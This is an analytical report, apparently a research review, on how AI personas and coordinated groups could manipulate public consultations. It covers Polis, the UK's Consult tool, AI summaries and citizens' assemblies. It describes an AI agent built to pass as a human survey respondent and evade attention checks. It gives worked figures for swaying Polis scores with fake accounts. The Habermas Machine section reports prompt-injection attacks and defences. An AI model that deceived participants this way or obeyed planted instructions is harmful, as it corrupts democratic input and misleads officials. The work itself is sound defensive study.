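On factual claims, a unanimous majority moved opinions faster and further than a gradual one. The difference was 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations, which is medium to large. Midway through the chat, participants facing the majority had also gained more confidence than those with a single opponent. On questions of values, the differences were small and inconsistent. People seem to have relied on the agents' agreement much more to judge what is true than to decide what they should want.

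The large effect measures how far opinions moved in either direction, so it includes people who moved away from the agents. When direction is counted, a majority shifted opinions about 4 points more than diffusion did on the 100-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Some participants thought the agents sounded scripted, concluded that they were working together and held their original view more firmly. This fits Tanasoca's argument that agreement counts as evidence only if the people agreeing have judged for themselves. The study had no group of three human opponents, so it can't show whether people conform more to AIs or to other people.

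*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Russian bank Sberbank, did include a human majority. The researchers gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of them, participants first heard an answer that most people in their culture would reject. One group heard it from six other people on a video call, all of them actors. A second group heard it from a supposed AI, which was really an experimenter playing recordings. For a third group, the "AI" added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered alone.

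The study compared six people with one artificial voice, so it doesn't show how much influence a majority of AIs would have. On an index where a lower number means more conformity, the score was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The first two conditions each differed from the third by about 0.8 standard deviations. Venerina and colleagues conclude that an AI that explains itself has about as much influence as a human majority, but their data do not rule out a sizeable difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap of 0.11 between those two conditions runs from about −0.19 to 0.40, and its upper end is larger than the gap between the two AI conditions. The six people also gave no reasons, so the study can't separate the effect of hearing an argument from the effect of who made it.

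The more useful finding for public forums is the difference between what participants said aloud and what they then wrote on a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group with the AI that gave reasons. Many people had apparently gone along with the six others in public but kept their own view. A majority may therefore have more effect in a meeting where people speak in turn than in a private online vote, while an argument that convinces someone will also affect how she votes in private.

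### A simulated crowd

All of those experiments involved real people. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated an online discussion among 200 "human-like" agents, language models with opinion profiles taken from Reddit users. The researchers then added 80 agents that always argued against the majority's view. After 50 rounds, opposition to capitalism had risen by 33.2 percentage points compared with a run without the added agents. The opposing view gained 21.5 points on Brexit, 12.5 on abortion and 0.5 on feminism.

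This study shows how language models imitating Reddit users respond to other language models, so no human changed their mind in it. A model may change its stated position after repeated arguments more or less easily than the user it imitates. Although He and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, they also write that AI agents can "systematically program collective beliefs", which a simulation of this kind can't establish.

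The simulation can suggest what to test on people. On abortion, 5 or 20 opposing agents among the 200 had no detectable effect, but 40 did. In a smaller run with 50 simulated people, however, a single agent raised the opposing view from 10.4% to 42.9% when everyone saw its posts. If people behaved at all like this, an operator would gain more from being seen by everyone than from adding accounts. A council website that shows every visitor the same few comments at the top would then be more vulnerable to manipulation than a large social network.

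### How much carries over to a policy debate

People should be harder to sway in a debate about a bus lane than in the shape-naming game. Someone who will lose a parking space isn't paid to adopt her neighbours' description of the scheme. She also has reasons for her view, whereas the students had none for preferring a rabbit to a triangle. The game is better evidence about questions nobody has a firm view on yet, such as what to call a proposal or which problems to discuss first. Those choices can still affect the result, since residents may respond differently to a "road closure" than to a "safe street".

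The agents in the game had influence because they used similar language, not because they were instructed to push a particular description. If a third of the real residents in an online discussion asked the same chatbot to word their contributions, its vocabulary might also spread to the others, even with no personas involved. An official who noticed the similar language could easily mistake the residents for a coordinated campaign.

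The group chat with three AIs is closer to a policy debate in subject matter but further from one in its participants. A persona poses as a resident, so the reader has no obvious reason to discount it. It can also claim to have seen three accidents at the junction, which a declared AI can't credibly do. Lee and Lee's results suggest that a false majority would do more damage on a question like whether the junction is dangerous than on one like whether safety is worth the loss of parking, but nobody has tested this with undisclosed personas.

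The experiment closest to a debate among strangers is Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. Groups of four or five people discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes, and a bot joined some of the groups. In the larger of the paper's two studies, with 2,611 participants, groups with the bot raised a wider range of arguments, including when the bot was labelled as AI. A declared AI participant could therefore help an organiser gather arguments, but it would not help them find out how many people hold a view.

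Declared agents can also change people's policy preferences. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), participants who had given informed consent changed their preferences after each process they tried, and changed them more after discussing a policy themselves than when AI agents represented them. The researchers had instructed the agents to be honest. The result shows that people will revise their policy views in conversation with an AI that does not deceive them, though an operator of personas would not require such honesty.

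An experiment could test the effect of false majorities directly without repeating what happened on Reddit. Researchers would recruit several hundred small groups of strangers to discuss a local policy, tell everyone that some participants might be AI, and randomly assign groups to hear the same argument from one AI persona or four. In other groups, paid human actors would make the argument. Participants would give their opinions privately before the discussion, immediately afterwards, and a month later, once they had learned which participants were personas. The last answer matters most for a council that discovers fake participants after a consultation has closed, because it would show whether telling people about the deception undoes its effect.

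## Polis, AI summaries and other tools that turn many inputs into one result

The experiments with AI participants measured whether those participants changed what people thought or said. But if software combines the contributions and officials mainly read the result, an operator may only need to change that result, without changing anyone's mind. The number of personas this takes depends on how the software combines the contributions.

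### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, the platform where people vote on one another's short statements, uses a published method, which the Computational Democracy Project set out in a 2021 paper. It works as follows:

1. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone has not seen a statement, it fills the gap with that statement's average. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.
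2. It reduces the table to a flat map by principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which the votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the map into two, three, four and then five groups, and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.
4. For each statement, it estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees, and multiplies these estimates together.

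The last step produces a score called group-informed consensus ("group-aware" in the 2021 paper). In full, it is the product, over all groups, of

(1 + number in the group who agree) / (2 + number in the group who voted)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted yet. Because the score is a product, a statement does well only if every group tends to agree with it. According to the paper, this helps protect against a tyranny of the majority.

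Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to consult people on whether and how Uber should operate there. After the software and the moderators removed unsuitable statements and people who had cast too few votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The participants split into a group for Uber and a group against it, but both groups agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance for their passengers. Officials could therefore regulate insurance without first settling the dispute about Uber itself.

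### An invented minority

Suppose 200 real people vote on a statement and fall into two groups of 100. In the first group, 80 people agree with the statement, and in the second, 70 do. An operator then adds personas that all reject it. The table shows how the score changes.

| Who votes | Group 1 | Group 2 | Personas' own group | Consensus score | Simple agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people only | 81/102 | 71/102 | – | 0.55 | 75% |
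| 50 personas, placed in group 2 | 81/102 | 71/152 | – | 0.37 | 60% |
| 50 personas, placed in a third group | 81/102 | 71/102 | 1/52 | 0.01 | 60% |
| 10 personas, placed in a third group | 81/102 | 71/102 | 1/12 | 0.05 | 71% |

The personas do far more damage as a separate group than as infiltrators. The formula ignores group size, so a group of ten can all but veto a statement by rejecting it. The score is designed this way because a simple percentage would let 200 people outvote a minority of 50 every time. But the software identifies a minority only by similar rows in a table, and 50 personas can produce the same rows as 50 people with an unusual point of view. Giving small groups less weight would make Polis harder to manipulate, but it would also protect real minorities less.

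A false group can promote statements as well as block them. A statement that 80 people in the first group accept but only 20 in the second scores 0.16. If the 50 personas accept this statement and reject everything else, its score barely changes, while the more popular statement falls from 0.55 to 0.01, so the divisive statement now ranks higher.

To get a group of their own, the personas would need to vote alike on many statements and differently from both real groups. One unusual vote is not enough, because the map reflects votes on all the statements. Accounts that vote this way land close together on the map, forming the kind of cluster the software is designed to detect. The voting takes little effort, since 50 accounts can pass the seven-vote minimum with 350 clicks.

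Infiltrating a real group is harder, because the personas have to vote as its members do on everything except the target. A simple script could not do this well when participants keep adding new statements, but a language model could read each one and vote as, say, a taxi driver probably would. Polis itself does no language processing, so the score does not depend on how well a persona writes, or whether it writes at all.

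Personas could also affect which statements people see. Polis chooses statements semi-randomly, and a statement's chance of being shown depends partly on the square of the estimated share of people who agree with it. Suppose 20 personas are the first to vote on a new statement and all disagree. The estimated share would be 1/22, compared with 21/22 if all 20 had agreed. Under the 2021 formula, with everything else equal, Polis would show the statement 441 times less often than if they had agreed. Few real people would then see it and be able to correct the early votes.

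### What the makers say about gaming

The 2021 paper discusses many limitations, including small groups, leading questions and biased moderators, but not fake accounts. Polis's makers address fake accounts in *Gaming Polis*, a short Computational Democracy Project page for organisers. They acknowledge several ways to game the system and say that many would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data", but decline to give details because that could speed up an arms race.

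They also insist that extremism is not gaming, and that a large turnout from one camp is valuable because organisers may know less about its views than they think. They are right, but this makes the problem difficult, because an organiser who removes a tight cluster of hostile voters for looking suspicious may be removing the minority that the score is meant to protect.

The claim about detection is plausible for crude attacks, because fifty accounts that give identical answers to 30 statements would stand out to anyone who looked at the table. It is less plausible for infiltrators who vary their other votes and agree with one another only on the target. The makers say that gaming is not a concern for most organisations. For large ones for which it is, they offer to discuss safeguards, including rules on who may take part and further analysis of the votes afterwards. Organisers can already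 ask people to log in through a social media account, or embed Polis in a website that has its own accounts.

*What we think about Polis*, by the developers of another civic platform, agoracitizen.network, is less reassuring. It says that one person can take part under many identities by using several devices or disguising their connection, and that this keeps Polis from growing beyond trusted communities. The developers have an interest in making this criticism, since they plan to combine Polis's algorithm with their own identity checks. But it is fair for any conversation that people can join through a link without logging in.

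### What verified voters can still do

Identity checks that stop one person from voting 50 times would still let 50 real people work together. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) studies what such a coalition can do when every voter is verified and votes at most once. It considers a poll in which people submit arguments for and against a proposal. Each voter sees at most 20 arguments from each side before voting, so the poll needs a rule for choosing them.

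The paper's scoring rule is public and does not use the text of the arguments. An argument earns points for its own endorsements, plus a share of the endorsements of any argument it claims to support or rebut. In the paper's example about night buses, an argument with 12 endorsements rebuts an objection with 39, so it scores 12 + 0.5 × 39 = 31.5. The added points make voters who might accept the objection more likely to see the rebuttal.

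The researchers simulated 1,000 voters and measured coverage, the share of all reasons submitted so far that appeared in the arguments a voter saw. Without a coalition, coverage averaged about 0.82. They then had a coalition of up to a quarter of the voters submit arguments that all repeated the same two reasons, and link those arguments to the most endorsed ones.

| Coalition's share of voters | Coverage, each link counted in full | Coverage, links weighted by number of backers |
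|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 15% | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The last column shows the researchers' defence, which makes a link worth more when more separate people have asserted it. It helps, but it still leaves voters with less than half of the reasons when the coalition is at its largest. (The paper's abstract gives the two figures for a quarter of voters as 0.34 and 0.44, but its detailed results consistently show the lower ones.)

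Repetition caused most of the loss of coverage. When Syed and colleagues had a coalition of the same size submit just as many arguments but with varied reasons, coverage fell only to 0.75 under the defence. The coalition also could not beat the defence by having members back one another's links, because this left fewer members to submit arguments. With groups of 50 backing each argument, coverage recovered to 0.76.

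A limit of one argument per person would not have helped either, because the 250 coalition members submitted only about one each. Their roughly 250 arguments dominated because only about one in ten of the other 750 voters wrote anything, for a total of 76 arguments. A campaign group with 250 willing members and a chatbot could do the same without inventing anyone or breaking any rule, so a search for fake accounts would find none.

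The simulated voters never change their opinions, so the study shows what a coalition can hide from people but not how this would affect their votes. The number of arguments that ordinary voters write is also an assumption, and the coalition would do less damage if more voters wrote arguments.

Organisers could instead choose arguments at random. With a coalition of a quarter of the voters, random selection covered more of the reasons (0.44) than the published rule did even with the defence, but it mostly showed people arguments that few others had endorsed. An organiser who wants voters to see every reason might accept that, but one who wants them to see what their neighbours find convincing would not.

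### Sorting written responses

Most consultations collect text instead of votes, and someone has to reduce it to a list of points. US agencies already use software to group near-identical comments, as the tax authorities did for their rule on digital assets. AI tools sort responses by meaning, so they can also group 300 comments that make the same point in different words.

The UK government's tool for this is Consult. According to its official record, *Consult*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in May 2025, a language model first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. The model then extracts topics from batches of responses, merges similar topics, rewords them neutrally and assigns each response to the topics it mentions. Officials can edit the list of topics, then see how often each one appeared and open the original responses.

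In *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (2025), Horton reports that Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in around two hours. The government has a waitlist for the tool and plans a full rollout in 2027, according to its guidance page *Consult* (2026). Other departments are working on similar tools. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) evaluates one, and MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes the housing ministry's trial of AI on responses to local development plans.

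The largest published test is *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built the tool. In a consultation on disability benefits, 125 reviewers checked how Consult had sorted 87,738 answers. They left 73% of its assignments unchanged in the main phase, whereas two reviewers who checked the same answers agreed completely 65% of the time. The team concluded that Consult matched the reviewers more closely than they matched each other.

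That comparison is biased toward Consult because every reviewer started from its assignments and corrected them. Two reviewers could differ if either made a change, but Consult and a reviewer could differ only if that reviewer made one. Almost any reasonable first draft would agree with the reviewers more often than they agreed with each other. An earlier and much smaller test in DSIT's record compared Consult and two policy advisers with a senior colleague's answers. Consult matched the senior colleague's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the advisers. That result is less impressive, but still useful for a first sort.

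Both tests measured whether Consult puts responses under the right headings, not whether the responses came from real people. The department's list of risks covers bias, opaque models, specialist language and the legal duty to consider responses, but not coordinated or planted submissions.

Volume matters because officials look at how common each theme is, and the Incubator for AI explains that their interpretation depends more on which themes are most frequent than on the exact numbers. Suppose 5,000 people answer a question about a bypass, and 1,500 mention noise while 1,200 mention lost trade for local shops. An operator who wants trade to come first needs 301 persona answers that mention it. Since Consult can assign one answer to several themes, the same 301 could also promote a second theme. A more accurate tool would not help, because it would count the personas' answers more reliably,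 however differently they were worded.

Sorting comments by theme spares officials from comparing thousands that make the same few points in different words. If an agency needs only the points and ignores how many comments make each one, personas gain little by repeating them.

The wording of AI-written responses may also change the list of themes. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI-generated comments on US rules with comments from people, finds that 60% of the claims in the AI comments were procedural, against 16% in the human ones. Only 0.8% of the AI claims came from experience. A large batch of such comments on a docket would make the public look more concerned with procedure than it is. An operator could change this mix by asking the model for personal stories, as the researchers on r/changemyview did when they let their model invent a past for each persona.

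### Whose views an AI summary leaves out

A written summary can distort opinion even without numbers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on opinions from people in the United States. For two of the questions, on tariffs and how AI changes life, the researchers gave the models 1,000 opinions each and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most Americans' views.

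The summaries represented these self-described minorities less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for the question on AI. When the researchers used software to identify opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen sets of opinions showed almost no gap, so the difference in group size does not explain the effect. The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference.

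These gaps are small, and the scores come from a model that the researchers trained on human ratings. Its scores correlated only moderately with those ratings (about 0.48), but nearly all the differences point the same way. One possible reason is that people who felt they were in a minority often sounded unsure, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", which the researchers think made their views easier to overlook. Personas could avoid this disadvantage by sounding certain every time.

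Because Polis gives every group a veto, an operator does best there by inventing a small, distinct minority. Inventing a majority works better against an AI summary, which favours what many people say. It also turns some real majorities into minorities that the summary covers less well. Using both tools on the same consultation would make a false result harder to produce, unless the operator could take part freely in both.

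### AI mediators and planted instructions

Some systems write a statement on behalf of a group instead of a summary for officials. The best known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In a 2023 experiment in the UK, groups of about five people wrote their opinions on an issue such as the minimum wage. The AI drafted statements meant to win the whole group's support. Members chose among the drafts, criticised them and then selected a final version.

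*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) recounts that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated the AI's as better at reflecting minority views. The lead is modest, and this was an early result with a model that newer ones have since overtaken. This result is compatible with the finding that summaries neglect minorities, because a dissenter is much easier to include among five people than among 1,000, and dissenters in the experiment could object to the draft.

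Gudiño-Rosero, whose doctoral thesis includes a chapter on attacks against such systems, used opinions from the same experiment to test a different kind of manipulation. A participant can submit text that addresses the AI instead of the other members and tells it what the group's statement should say. Language models sometimes follow such instructions because they do not reliably distinguish them from the material they are meant to summarise.

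He replaced one opinion in each group with a planted instruction and had seven language models write the group's statement. The instruction often changed the statement's position, especially when opinion was evenly divided, which is when a group most needs a trustworthy statement. An instruction to support the policy turned ambiguous statements into agreement in 79% of cases and opposing statements into agreement in 58%.

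Defences reduced the effect of planted instructions but did not remove it. For one model, the instructions changed the statement's position 57.9% of the time without protection, and 20.2% of the time after Gudiño-Rosero screened out suspicious texts, reduced each remaining opinion to a position with a short list of reasons, and trained the model to count the positions before writing. A drawback for organisers is that the protected system also reached a different position from the unprotected one in about 15% of cases without planted instructions.

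The models were small, chosen partly for their low cost, and larger models may be more resistant. The test also covered only the first stage of the original procedure. In the full version, five people who had mostly opposed a policy would have read a statement in favour of it, and would probably have objected.

One planted instruction can be enough to distort an AI summary, so the operator does not need many personas or a false identity, and verifying participants would not prevent it. Letting participants check the result offers better protection. An organiser who uses AI to summarise 5,000 responses could send the draft to a random sample of respondents and ask whether it reflects what they said.

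## Citizens' assemblies, where participants are chosen by lot

An operator who wants to place an AI persona in a citizens' assembly first needs an invitation, because the organisers choose members by lot. Members usually meet in person, so the operator also needs a real person to attend.

There appears to be no published case of an assembly seating an AI persona or any other invented person. In the closest case, in Ireland in 2018, the members were real people, but a recruiter had bypassed the lottery.

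### One Irish assembly, from the letter to the vote

Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, set up an assembly in February 2023 to recommend ways of reducing the harm that illegal drugs cause. Its 99 members of the public and a chairman, Paul Reid, met over six weekends between April and October (Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use, 2024).

Organisers of the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use wrote to 20,000 randomly selected households, and one person from each could apply, according to the assembly's *Selection of members*. About 1,500 did, according to *Orientation* (2023), the assembly's slides for members. Under the rules on the Citizens' Assembly website, people cannot volunteer without a letter or pass one to another address, and staff check the applications. For two assemblies in 2022, the Citizens' Assembly also required a unique code from each applicant, which stopped two households from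 using the same letter. An AI persona can fill in the form, but its operator would need the cooperation of someone at an invited address.

Staff then selected 99 applicants to match the census on age, gender and region, and more loosely on occupation and language. A language model gives applicants little advantage at this stage, because they supply demographic details rather than an essay. Anyone holding a letter could still lie about their job, but they would not need AI to do so.

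The members met at a hotel in Malahide and at Dublin Castle. They visited treatment services, questioned speakers, and held a total of almost 250 hours of discussions at small tables with professional facilitators. To place an invented resident in the room, an operator would have to hire an actor. The actor could prepare with a chatbot but would have to keep up the part for six weekends, so bribing a real member would probably be easier.

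Members voted by secret ballot, and at least two of them helped to oversee the count. Most of the 36 recommendations passed comfortably, but members decided by a single vote not to recommend legalising cannabis. If an impostor who favoured legalisation had taken the seat of one member who opposed it, the result would have flipped.

Ordinary mistakes can also decide a vote that close. Bürgerrat's *Citizens' want to improve Irish drug policy* quotes a member, Kerry Anne Lawless, as saying that more than 15 of her colleagues had been confused about the options on one ballot. She unsuccessfully asked the chairman to rerun it.

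### Seven members who skipped the lottery

In January 2018 an earlier Irish assembly, the Citizens' Assembly, voted on how the country should hold referendums. It later announced that seven of the voters had been recruited improperly. Its recruitment company, RED C, was supposed to find members by knocking on doors in set areas. One recruiter had instead found people through friends and family and phoned them.

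All seven were replacements for members who had left, and the recruiter found them over Christmas. The assembly's staff discovered the problem through a random check. They barred the seven from further meetings, and the chair, Mary Laffoy, ruled that the majority view could not be determined on four questions, two of which had passed with 52% and 51%.

The case shows that someone inside the recruitment process can bypass a lottery more easily than an outsider can manipulate it. It doesn't show how well an assembly would spot a persona, because the people involved were real and spoke for themselves. Late replacements are a weak point because organisers need them quickly. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) studies how to choose the original members so that the panel stays representative after some drop out, which would reduce the need for replacements.

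Random checks are likely to expose a group but can easily miss one person. If staff had checked 20 of the 99 members, they would have had about an 80% chance of finding at least one of seven improper recruits, but only a 20% chance of finding a single impostor. Staff can check every member of an assembly this small, whereas the air quality district in Southern California could not do the same for 20,000 emails.

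### What the lottery is worth

Suppose organisers post 20,000 letters in a country with 2 million addresses. Each address has a 1% chance of receiving one, so an operator who controls 200 addresses can expect two letters. If 1,500 people apply for 99 seats, as in 2023, each application has on average a 6.6% chance of success. An operator who applies with both letters has roughly a one in eight chance of seating anyone, and would need to control about 1,500 addresses to expect one seat.

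The operator has an advantage over honest households because it would apply in response to every invitation letter, whereas only 7.5% of the invited Irish households applied. Each of its addresses is therefore about 13 times as likely as an ordinary address to produce a member. This advantage would shrink if more honest households applied.

Now suppose the organisers let anyone sign up online, and 200 fake volunteers join 1,000 real ones. Even if the final members are drawn at random, fakes would fill about 17 of 100 seats on average before any checks, because they make up a sixth of the pool. That is more than a hundred times as many seats as the 200 addresses would bring. Fake volunteers also cost almost nothing to create, while each address is a real home that somebody has to control.

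### Quotas that are hard to fill

These figures assume that every applicant has the same chance of being selected. Quotas make the chances unequal, because some groups volunteer much less than others and organisers have to select a larger share of the volunteers from those groups.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies*, illustrate this with a ten-person panel on climate policy. In the population, 80% of people are more concerned about climate change and 20% are less concerned, so the panel reserves eight seats for the first group and two for the second. But of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8/96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. If he claims to be less concerned, he competes with four others for two seats, and his chance rises to 40%.

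An operator can give all the personas whichever trait is scarce. The last column of the table adds ten personas, all claiming the same view, to the example's 100 volunteers.

| Claimed view | Real volunteers | Seats | Chance for a truthful volunteer | Seats ten personas could expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 96 | 8 | 8% | 0.75 |
| Less concerned | 4 | 2 | 50% | 1.43 |

The personas would nearly double their expected seats by claiming to worry less about the climate, which is the scarce view. They would take 71% of the seats reserved for people who hold that view, leaving 29% for the minority the quota was meant to protect.

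Combining several quotas can make matters worse. Suppose half of a panel must be under 45 and half must have no degree. Most volunteers are older graduates, some are young graduates or older non-graduates, and none is a young non-graduate. The quotas require one young non-graduate for every older graduate on the panel, so no older graduate can have a seat. Then one applicant falsely claims to be a young non-graduate. A selection method that tries to raise the lowest chances of selection will choose him every time, because an older graduate can have a seat only if he does. Flanigan and colleagues used a case with this structure to prove that Leximin, a widely used method of this kind, can guarantee a liar a seat however many people volunteer.

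Better selection methods limit the harm from manipulation. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) proposes a method called Goldilocks, which avoids giving any volunteer a very high or very low chance of selection. In seven of nine real datasets, its highest and lowest chances were both within 10% of the best achievable. In four of the nine, however, the quotas were so tight that at least one volunteer was guaranteed a seat under any method.

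De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, propose choosing with equal probability among all the panels that satisfy the quotas. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas, but their software is much faster. It handled 78 of 86 real selection problems. They proved that the method's resistance to false claims is close to the best possible when the pool is large, and they are making it available to organisers. The wide range of possible panels also makes it harder for an outsider to predict whom to bribe.

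No method can remove the incentive to lie while volunteers are unrepresentative and the panel must be representative. Organisers can reduce it by sending more letters, loosening the tightest quotas, and avoiding quotas on traits they cannot check. Documents can confirm an applicant's age and address, but not how much she worries about the climate. Baharav and Flanigan report anecdotes from practitioners that some real applicants already misstate their traits, usually by claiming to belong to a more marginalised group. These applicants appear to act alone.

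In the worst case, a well-chosen lie could raise the expected number of seats for the operator with two letters from 0.13 to nearly two. The random posting of letters would then be the lottery's only remaining protection.

### Recruiting and meeting online

Organisers who recruit through an online survey panel lose the protection of inviting people by post. Panel members sign up to answer questionnaires, usually for small payments, so AI personas may already be on the panel when the organiser draws lots from it.

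Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI agent could pass as a human survey respondent. He gave it an age, income, education and home state, and had it remember its earlier answers. The agent imitated human reading times and typed with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

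The agent also adjusted its knowledge to its persona. It named 30% of US state capitals correctly when the persona had less than a high-school education and 95.5% when the persona had a postgraduate degree. Its overall score of about 75% was implausibly high for ordinary respondents, which might give it away. But a recruiter checking for contradictions between an applicant's age, family and housing would probably find none.

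Westwood's tests show that an agent can get through a questionnaire, but they don't measure how many panel members are agents. He cites a company's estimate that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, though not specifically because of AI. In another sample he cites, 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Those respondents may well be real people who wanted help with writing and who would be legitimate members of an assembly.

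Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood and others overstate the threat and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. These ties are a reason to read the reply carefully, but they reasonably argue that a successful demonstration is weak evidence of how common the fraud is. For an assembly, whether the fraud is possible matters more than how common it is, because a determined operator needs to get only a few personas onto one panel.

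A persona that passes the questionnaire must then meet people. Researchers who hold paid online interviews and focus groups have already encountered impostor participants, real people who invent an illness or an occupation to qualify for the fee. An online mini-public that pays its members would attract them too. A chatbot can help an impostor prepare a consistent life story, but the impostor is still a person with a false identity, who could try to hold several seats only if the meetings were at different times or the cameras were off.

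Requiring cameras makes it harder to use a fake persona but does not rule it out. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. The Hong Kong authorities later said that the footage had been prepared beforehand and did not interact with him. A fake assembly member would have to answer unexpected questions from the same small group for hours, which is much harder. Software that replaces a face and voice live has improved since then, and an operator could combine it with a language model or a hired speaker. There is no known case of anyone doing this in an assembly.

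Organisers of online assemblies can keep much of the letter's protection by posting a code to each member's home and meeting each member once in person. Digital credentials that prove someone is a single real person might eventually provide the same protection with less travel.

### Submissions, experts and the debate outside

The drugs assembly also invited submissions from the public, which were far easier to fake than a member. The assembly's *Submissions to the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use* counts 775 valid submissions, 657 of them from individuals. If 200 AI personas had each added a submission, they would have made up 23% of the individual submissions. In the tobacco consultation in Britain, the same 200 would have been a very small share of the tens of thousands of responses. Nothing suggests that any of the Irish submissions came from personas.

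Members could read the submissions on the assembly's website, and staff presented the results of the consultation at the fourth meeting. It is unclear how much the consultation influenced the votes, because members also heard from 130 contributors. Members also visited treatment centres, so they would have weighed a false story about one against what they had seen themselves.

Some submissions could reach officials without that competition. They described possible medical benefits of cannabis, psilocybin and other substances, which the assembly considered outside its remit and did not deliberate on. It still recommended sending these submissions to a parliamentary committee and the Department of Health, for referral to regulators and researchers (recommendation 35). It also suggested giving the department a compendium of all the submissions (recommendation 34). An operator could therefore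 have used the assembly to pass stories from invented patients to officials without persuading any member. The officials would need to know that the assembly had not tested those stories.

Expert evidence is harder to fake in person. The 130 contributors included academics, police, service providers and people who had used drugs, and the rules required speakers to disclose conflicts of interest. An invented professor could submit a paper with false data, but would be unlikely to get through a question session in person in Malahide. Someone trying to steer the members would find it more practical to use a real expert with a one-sided view, but whether that expert gets to speak depends on who draws up the list of speakers.

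Members also went home between meetings, sometimes for two months. They had agreed not to comment publicly on the issues until the final report was out, but they could still read what others posted. AI personas could have filled a local group with stories about drug dealing or lives ruined by prison. In a group chat experiment with agents that were openly AI, unanimous agreement moved people's beliefs about facts more than their values, so false claims about crime rates might have been more effective than appeals to principle.

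The assembly's rules exclude any person or organisation that contacts a member to influence their views. The threat of exclusion deters a charity that hopes to speak at the next meeting, but excluding an AI persona does its operator no harm. An operator could also write to members in a rival group's name to get that group excluded. Staff should confirm who sent a message before excluding anyone.

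### What practitioners worry about now

The people who run mini-publics describe more familiar dangers. For *Deliberative Integrity* (Parry and Curato, 2025), Lucy Parry and Nicole Curato interviewed 62 people from around the world who work on mini-publics, including some who commission and design them. Curato, in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*, summarises five areas of risk:

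- Organisers depend on contracts and grants, and some feel compelled to accept projects with too little time or a predetermined outcome.
- Commissioning authorities narrow the question or restrict which experts members hear.
- Organisers follow a standard design even where it doesn't suit local conditions or the participants' needs.
- Decisions about experts, agendas and the final report are often opaque.
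- Authorities ignore the recommendations, or never explain what they will do with them.

Fake participants are not on the list. That is weak evidence that they are rare, because the interviews were about integrity in general and most of the technology that would make personas useful in an assembly is recent. It is better evidence about priorities, since a ministry that wants a particular answer can choose the question and the speakers without needing to plant a fake participant.

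Safeguards against such influence are uneven. *How should deliberative mini-publics be governed?* (Policy & Politics, 2025) notes that mini-publics, unlike elections, have no generally accepted standards for protecting their integrity. *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026) uses the Irish assemblies to argue that evaluations should examine who makes these decisions as well as how well the members deliberate. In Ireland, the Oireachtas sets the terms of reference and the prime minister nominates the chair, but the assembly then works independently and publishes its evidence.

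The threat from outsiders may grow. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?*, a study of the permanent citizens' council in the Belgian region of Ostbelgien, warns that as mini-publics gain prominence, they will become more attractive targets for the wealthy and powerful. AI personas would give them another tool, most useful in the submissions and the surrounding debate.

### Could assemblies replace open consultations?

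If AI can flood any open consultation, a government might reasonably prefer to ask 99 people whose identities it can check, because an operator who can send a million comments gets no extra votes in the assembly. This is a strong argument when the goal is to learn what a cross-section of the public thinks after studying an issue.

But assemblies are too demanding for routine use. The Irish assembly took seven months and needed facilitators, a hotel, travel, childcare and small payments to members. Even so, 46% of the members who gave feedback after the first weekend said they had too little time for discussion. Ireland held six assemblies between 2013 and October 2024, including its constitutional convention. A US agency that writes dozens of rules a year could not hold one for each.

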